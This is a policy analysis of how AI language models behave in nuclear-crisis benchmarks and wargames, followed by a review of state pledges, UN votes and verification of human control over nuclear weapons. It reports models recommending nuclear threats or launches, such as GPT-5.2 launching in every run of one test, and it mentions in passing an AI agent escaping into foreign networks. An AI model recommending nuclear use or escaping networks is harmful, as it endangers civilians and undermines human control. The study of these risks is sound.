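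Across all the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. A model choosing at random would have picked one of the two nuclear options 40 per cent of the time.

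A model's record on escalation is a poor guide to its other advice. GLM and Gemini rejected arms-control agreements about 70 per cent of the time, although Gemini was the model most likely to recommend no escalation in a crisis. Every model almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them. The results on stopping other countries' weapons programmes need more care, because the published example swaps the labels for military action and inaction, though this may only be a misprint.

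### Asking the same question again

The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs of a model gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts overall, with rates from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. On 11 per cent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all.

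A single test can therefore mislead. If a model picks a nuclear option one time in five on a particular question, a tester who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of missing it, and one who asks five times will still miss it about a third of the time. But consistency does not make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

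The share of nuclear options varied widely with the country the model was advising. Averaged across all eight models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan, 17 per cent for both Russia and France, and just under 10 per cent for the United States. GLM's share was 55 per cent for North Korea and 13 per cent for the United States.

Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because governments have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The differences could still mislead planners in a military exercise. If they had GLM play North Korea, they would face an opponent that often turned to nuclear options, whether or not the real government would.

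Adding alarming sentences to a scenario had less effect. One version added that the state's survival was at risk and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear options from 16 to 24 per cent for DeepSeek, from 13 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 21 to 25 per cent for GLM. The share did not change significantly for the other five models. A version that mentioned a tactical rather than a strategic strike had a significant effect only on DeepSeek. The sentences about the state's survival and about officials favouring a strike always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

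The researchers also checked whether the fixed options forced models into answers they would not otherwise give. They repeated a small sample of the questions with "none of the above" added and asked any model that chose it to suggest an alternative. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects. Only one of the 40 suggestions had a nuclear element. Many, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, combined the listed options or attached conditions.

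For 28 of the 40 suggestions, at least one of two experts judged that the closest listed option was the one the same model had usually picked before. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The listed options therefore seem to capture the general direction of most answers, but not the conditions a model would attach. Those missing conditions matter most for arms control, where all 14 answers that rejected the list proposed conditional cooperation.

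### GPT-5.2 in three different tests

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how strongly a test's design can affect its result. Nine models advised the only nuclear-armed state in a contest between two imaginary countries. The first nine rounds were fixed, and each model chose only the last move. The instructions said that the state's leaders expected to win, that a nuclear launch would win immediately and that the other side could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics.

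In English, GPT-5.2 launched in all 90 runs, including 30 in which its side was far ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of the runs in which its side was losing, but never when it was level or ahead. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

All three of these recent studies tested GPT-5.2, so the differences between its results come mainly from the tasks.

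| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Win a contest of up to 40 turns | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use 1 time in 6 |
| Payne, with a deadline | Win a contest of 12 to 20 turns | Reached that level 8 times in 8 |
| Touchent, in English | Make the last move against a rival that could not retaliate | Launched in 90 runs out of 90 |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Recommended a nuclear threat in 15% of answers and nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

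Part of the gap between the game and the benchmark arises because nuclear use is counted per game in the first and per answer in the second. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that used nuclear weapons on 5 per cent of turns would use them at least once in 56 per cent of 16-turn games. His models chose an action at or above the level of tactical nuclear use in 28 of about 616 decisions before each game's final turn, or less than 5 per cent. Including the final turns would probably raise that figure, since several of the most extreme moves came at the end.

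The game and the benchmark still differ, especially on threats. Outside the final turns, about 44 per cent of decisions in the game were at some nuclear level, compared with 8 to 23 per cent of answers in the benchmark. A nuclear level is easier to reach in the game because the lowest one is only an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration, whereas the benchmark goes straight from conventional force to a nuclear threat.

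Restraint could also lead to losses in the game. A model that held back could lose territory by the next turn, and it then had to decide again with its rival's escalation on record. The benchmark did not show a model any consequences after it recommended no escalation.

The instructions differed as well. Payne told the models to play particular leaders, one who worried about looking weak and another who was unpredictable and willing to take risks. Jensen and colleagues told them only that they were advisers on nuclear decisions. The benchmark's low rate of nuclear use therefore does not guarantee restraint when a model has a rival to beat, and Touchent's launch rates are weak evidence of how models would act in a crisis where the other side can retaliate.

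### Attempts to reduce escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried two simple ways to make a model escalate less. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' 2024 wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and ran it ten times under each condition. Their escalation score added 60 points for each nuclear action and subtracted two for each peaceful one.

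Asking the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted cut the average score by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions disappeared. Asking it to balance its goals against the risk of unintended reactions cut the score by 28 per cent. A 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference.

They also lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Lowering it from 1 to nearly 0 cut the score by 48 per cent. A low temperature makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of choosing a nuclear option and an 80 per cent chance of choosing restraint, halving the temperature cuts the nuclear share to about 6 per cent. But if the nuclear option starts at 80 per cent, the same change raises it to about 94 per cent. (This assumes that a single word decides the answer, whereas a real model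 may reason at length first.)

By this logic, a lower temperature should help most with models such as DeepSeek, which gave 78 per cent of its nuclear answers in the benchmark on questions where it also gave non-nuclear answers. It would have little effect on GPT-5.2, which launched every time in Touchent's test.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is thin for such a broad conclusion, because it comes from one small model in a scenario that began without a conflict. Their score also did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that surrendered to every invader could score very well.

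Touchent found that the language a model reasons in can also affect its choice. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was level with its rival, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese, but only when its side was already winning.

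In a follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the prompt in English with instructions on which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs or millions of deaths, although the prompt did not. Touchent suggests that the model is influenced by Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which was shaped by survivors' experiences, but cannot check this without access to the training data.

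This is not a dependable safeguard. Models that launched almost every time in English also did so in Japanese. Telling Claude to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent in the scenario where it was winning. An instruction that looks harmless can therefore make a model more aggressive.

### From a model's answer to a leader's decision

Neither Payne's game nor the benchmark shows what would happen if a model advised a real leader. In the game, the models played the leaders, and nobody could overrule them. In the benchmark, each model gave one recommendation and answered no follow-up questions. A real leader could ask what the enemy would do next, reject all the options or wait another day before deciding.

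The risk depends on how often a model recommends something dangerous and how often that changes the leader's decision. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in 15 per cent of crises, and a leader who would not otherwise have made one followed the advice one time in ten, the model would add a nuclear threat in 1.5 per cent of crises. These wargames and questionnaires provide some evidence of how often models recommend such threats, but measuring how often people follow the advice requires experiments on automation bias, like those with the West Point cadets. A nuclear threat is also not always bad advice, since deterrence depends on governments being willing to make some.

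There is also little evidence on whether human advisers would do better. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than their models were. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues put their scenarios to human players. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people directly, but their comparison had no nuclear options and used models from 2024 or earlier. Without human answers to the same questions, nobody can say whether recommending nuclear options 8 to 23 per cent of the time is more than human advisers would.

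The models in the 2026 studies are older than the leading models of late 2026, and newer versions may behave differently. The same model may also behave differently inside a military system with its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing such systems separately and studying how people use the systems' advice.

On about a quarter of the benchmark's escalation prompts, five attempts produced both a nuclear and a non-nuclear recommendation. An official who wants support for a nuclear threat could therefore ask the same question several times and show the leader only the answer that agrees. A test of the model alone would miss this selective reporting.

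## Can limits on AI in nuclear forces be agreed and checked?

A government can promise that humans will make every nuclear decision and still let an official keep questioning a language model until the model recommends a threat. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some statement about human control. Jensen and colleagues take this count from the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

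| State | Main statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
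| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgment in the field of nuclear weapons |
| India | Foreign secretary's speech in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations | Support for human control of decisions on nuclear use, and a call for others to endorse it |

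The wording that the United States, Britain and France agreed in 2022 covers the most, because actions critical to "informing" a decision should include warning and intelligence. But the three countries promised only that people would be involved, and an analyst could meet that standard by pasting a model's summary into a briefing. Congress mentioned only the execution of the president's decisions when it wrote the principle into the defence law for fiscal year 2025. China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 says humans must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and keep all relevant weapons systems under their control, but the quoted passage does not define control.

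### Whether Russia has made a pledge

In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz credited only Washington and Beijing with an informal understanding not to automate nuclear decisions. Their account differs from the count of seven states partly because of timing. In October 2025 *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), still listed Russia, India, Israel and North Korea as having no clear official position, which left five nuclear-armed states that had one. India and Russia both made statements in early 2026, bringing the count to seven.

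The rest of the gap depends on what counts as a pledge. In 2025 the Russian Federation told the UN that it considered human control over AI-enabled weapons "an important constraint", but it was referring to weapons in general and wanted each state to choose its own form of control. Russia was more specific in its report to the 2026 treaty conference, where it wrote that its president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons and that it ensures decisive human involvement as technology advances. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter that quotes the passage, calls this new and encouraging.

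The passage describes what Russia says it already does. It does not mention AI by name or promise any other state that the practice will continue. A count of official statements would therefore include Russia, but a count of explicit promises not to automate launch could reasonably leave it out. Perry World House applies a stricter standard and says no government has yet made a formal commitment to renounce letting an algorithm decide to launch.

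Russia also has an unusually loose idea of human control. In a position paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) wrote that control need not be direct, and that a state can also exercise it by testing a system well or by limiting its targets, area of operation and running time. The paper is not about nuclear weapons, but if Moscow applied the same idea to them, an automatic launch system that the president had approved and switched on in advance could count as under human control.

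### What diplomacy has produced so far

In May 2024 an American arms-control official, Paul Dean, publicly asked Russia and China to match the Western promise, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control their nuclear weapons*. Xi and Biden agreed on similar wording six months later. Either the request had some effect or Beijing gave up very little by agreeing. Ford thinks the two presidents picked "low-hanging fruit", since leaders were never likely to hand the launch decision to AI.

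The statement also left open what control requires. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests that, at a minimum, leaders should know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. Governments could meet most of this by changing how they label and present intelligence. Time is much harder to guarantee, because a declaration would not give a leader more time to decide if a missile were six minutes from landing.

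The UN General Assembly tried to turn the national statements into a common standard with *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution that Mexico proposed. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over all nuclear command, control and communications. It also urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that put this into practice, and to tell other countries voluntarily how they were doing it.

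The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The first six have nuclear weapons, and four of those six made statements about human control either before the vote or within months of it. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against the resolution.

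Russia's later position paper argues more generally that it is too early to discuss restrictions because states have not agreed on basic terms, including what "AI" means. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the American vote as consistent with Washington's wider outlook on advanced AI. Both countries also opposed a milder resolution arranging informal talks in Geneva on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. Britain and France neither opposed that resolution nor abstained, so they objected specifically to the nuclear one. Its scope is a likely reason. The nuclear resolution covers the entire command system and asks for a public account of how they control it, whereas their own pledge lets them decide which actions are critical.

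The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, which opened in New York on 27 April 2026, was another chance to reach agreement. Several groups of non-nuclear states wanted language on human control, and *Messages from Moscow* had expressed hope that Russia's new wording would make this a rare point of agreement. According to Perry World House, the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles but still could not get consensus. Participants at a later seminar co-hosted by the PIR Center (2026), a Russian institute, discussed disputes over the Iranian and Israeli nuclear programmes and the conduct of the Western nuclear powers. When every party has to accept the whole document, a provision on AI can fail even if they all support it. The conference could not have bound all nine nuclear-armed states anyway, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are outside the treaty.

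### The case for a binding rule

The Arms Control Association wants the major nuclear powers to commit formally to human control, ideally in a binding agreement. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a multilateral ban on automated launch, which each member would also write into its own law. They also propose that governments threaten sanctions against any state that their intelligence services catch building an automated launch system.

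A government that does not intend to automate nuclear launch gives up nothing by signing a treaty against it, and a law can outlast the leader who promised to keep humans in control. The Trump administration kept the Biden administration's wording on human control, but it could have dropped most of it without asking Congress. A treaty backed by domestic law would make a reversal slower and more public. This would matter most when a government was losing a war and wanted to automate a nuclear threat to save itself.

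A ban narrow enough for everyone to sign would leave out the dangers many analysts consider more likely, such as a false alarm that spreads through intelligence reports. Covering those dangers would require rules on how staff may use AI in warning and planning, and the vote on the UN resolution suggests most nuclear powers would refuse them.

### Smaller steps

A state can make its own nuclear forces safer without anyone else's agreement. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams calls for AI to be taken into account in fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic searches for ways a country's nuclear weapons could go off by accident, through misunderstanding or without authority. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave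 largely as their designers intended and can be tested adequately.

In peacetime, reviewers who traced each report back to its source could find flaws like the one in the fuel-depot example, where an intelligence summary seemed to confirm the alert it was based on. A country benefits from such a review even if its rivals do nothing, and it can keep the findings secret. But secrecy means that rivals learn very little, and a government that dislikes outside scrutiny can appoint friendly reviewers.

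Shared definitions would also require little from governments. American officials have defined a human "in the loop" as someone who selects and authorises each target. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. Two governments could sign the same sentence about human control, with one meaning that a person must approve any launch and the other that a launch goes ahead unless a person stops it. If a communications link broke in a crisis, the first arrangement would prevent a launch and the second would let it proceed. Su and colleagues also suggest that nuclear powers tell one another which features of AI systems they find destabilising.

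Hotlines and incident notices have the best record of surviving bad relations. In its 2026 report, Russia said conditions were wrong for new risk-reduction measures, but it listed notifications and communication lines among the existing ones it would keep. States could use the same channels to report a fault in warning software or an AI agent that had escaped into foreign networks. The receiving government might suspect a trick, but it would still be better off than if it had discovered the intrusion itself and heard nothing.

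### Wider limits on military AI

A pledge about launch decisions would have done little to help Pakistan in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at its air bases. According to Su and colleagues, the missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Supporters of wider limits argue that a nuclear war would start in conventional fighting that moves too fast for anyone to interpret, so rules that apply only from the launch order onwards would come too late.

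Chinese writers have worried about both AI used to inform leaders and AI used to find missiles. Su and colleagues translate a January 2025 essay from the journal *People's Tribune* by Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai specialist in cyberspace governance. Lu warned that opaque AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make people doubt the system in an emergency. A promise of human control would partly address that concern if governments took it seriously.

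A commitment to human control over nuclear weapons would not stop AI from being used to find them. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile missile launchers, which could threaten their ability to retaliate. Addressing this concern would mean limiting American satellites and the software that interprets their images. But Washington has long valued the ability to destroy part of an enemy's arsenal, and it uses the same satellites for many other purposes. Beijing may therefore see human control as the easier issue to settle, but think that limits on reconnaissance are what would make China safer.

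Broad limits also take longer to agree on. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without concluding a treaty. In December 2025 the United States and Russia voted against the latest resolution on them, and China abstained.

### Refusing to be bound

Russia's June paper makes the fullest official argument for waiting. It says that a ban on something nobody has defined would catch the wrong systems or none. Russia also asks who would decide whether a country's use of AI was "responsible", and suspects that the leading states would write the standards to keep their freedom of action while holding others back. The paper adds that humanitarian law already applies to AI-enabled weapons, and that better software could reduce human error and spare civilians.

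The suspicion about who writes the rules is reasonable, since governments seldom propose the arms-control terms that would hurt them most. The argument about definitions is less persuasive because Russia seems reluctant to define terms. It considers "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" too subjective to be appropriate subjects for the talks. It also opposes a new UN working group and insists on consensus, which lets any state block a result. These positions do little to show whether Russia holds its stated views sincerely or wants no limits at all.

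In the paper, Russia does accept transparency and confidence-building as topics for discussion, provided that states share information voluntarily. It also mentions exchanging good practice on the legal reviews that countries carry out before they adopt new weapons. This is far less than the Assembly asked for, but other governments could take it up.

### What could be checked

Nuclear arms inspectors have mostly counted and measured objects, and Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even if they could, a government might replace the inspected software the next day.

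Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a ban on automated launch might be impossible to verify. Some violations would be easier to catch, because a state that automates launch to frighten its rivals has to tell them about it. A system meant only to guarantee retaliation, as the Soviet Perimeter was, can be kept secret. If defectors, intercepted messages and observed tests together gave a 10 per cent chance each year of exposing such a system, the chance of exposure over ten years would be about 65 per cent. A ban would give the least protection during a crisis, when it matters most, because a government could then add an automatic mode to existing software with almost no risk of exposure.

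States could instead publish the steps that people must take before a launch. India has already disclosed that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use. Foreign intelligence services can then watch exercises to see whether crews wait for the order. Observation alone is weak evidence, since even the Perimeter test of 1984 looked ordinary to American intelligence. A state that wanted others to believe its procedures would do better to announce an exercise and explain beforehand what it would show.

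Limits on hardware can sometimes substitute for limits on software. A program cannot launch a warhead stored away from its missile, and satellites can detect at least some of the traffic between the two. China and India kept warheads and missiles apart, which was reassuring, but both countries may be moving away from this practice. Su and colleagues note that India's sealed missile canisters allow crews to fit warheads in advance. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's Rocket Force, wrote in 2020 that China could respond within minutes and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. The United States and Russia would have to give up launch on warning to offer the same reassurance, and neither shows any sign of wanting to.

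Perry World House considers testing standards a more promising subject for agreement because private companies develop the technology and the ways of testing it are already partly public. Governments could refer to those methods in an agreement without revealing a secret programme. They might, for example, agree to put nuclear scenarios to any model that supports their planners, repeat each question several times and report how often the answers changed. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and the models' answers, which governments could build on. A shared test would show that a government knew how to look for problems, but it would not prove that the system it actually used had passed. A developer could also train a model to do well on questions it had seen.

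Governments can also say where they use AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped it to interpret large streams of data. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes this as a cause for alarm. The statement is also more informative than another promise to keep humans in the loop. An official list of which functions use AI and which do not would give foreign analysts specific claims to test against their own intelligence, though they would have to allow for exaggeration.

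### Whether an agreement would last

In November 2026 Perry World House argued that people overstate the risk that the technology will change before diplomats can agree on a rule. It argued that the pace of military adoption is what matters for nuclear risk, and that armed forces adopt AI slowly because they have to change training, doctrine and routines. An agreement reached now would therefore apply to capabilities that take years to settle.

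The launch system itself does seem slow to adopt new technology. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a nuclear communications network until 2019. Nobody will connect a new AI model to missile silos a few weeks after its release, and commanders who care about reliability have good reasons to keep adoption slow.

The argument is weaker for everything around the launch system. Williams notes that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, and that many such uses have appeared in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Getting the first model approved and teaching people to work with it is slow, but after that a supplier can replace it with a much more capable one without changing the screens, manuals or staff. Habits that an agreement relied on, such as analysts checking a model's work because it often made mistakes, could disappear within one or two upgrades.

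AI research is moving so fast that there is little time to agree limits. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have lasted twelve years, while the AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. If AI also becomes good at writing military software and training people to use it, armed forces will adopt new systems faster, and past experience will be a poor guide to how quickly.

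How long an agreement lasts would depend heavily on whether it regulates actions or particular technologies. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. Better guidance computers never made that rule obsolete, because it applied to the tests whatever computers the missiles used. A rule that a named person must give the order to launch could last just as long. A ban on language models in early-warning centres might be out of date before the signatories ratified it, because engineers had switched to another kind of model or hidden a language model inside a larger program.

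Armed forces' slow adoption of AI is also partly a choice. They spend years on testing and training because they have the time, and a government that believes its rival is pulling ahead may decide it no longer does. Perry World House's argument therefore holds best while the nuclear powers do not greatly fear one another's AI, which is a reason to agree on the simple rules early.
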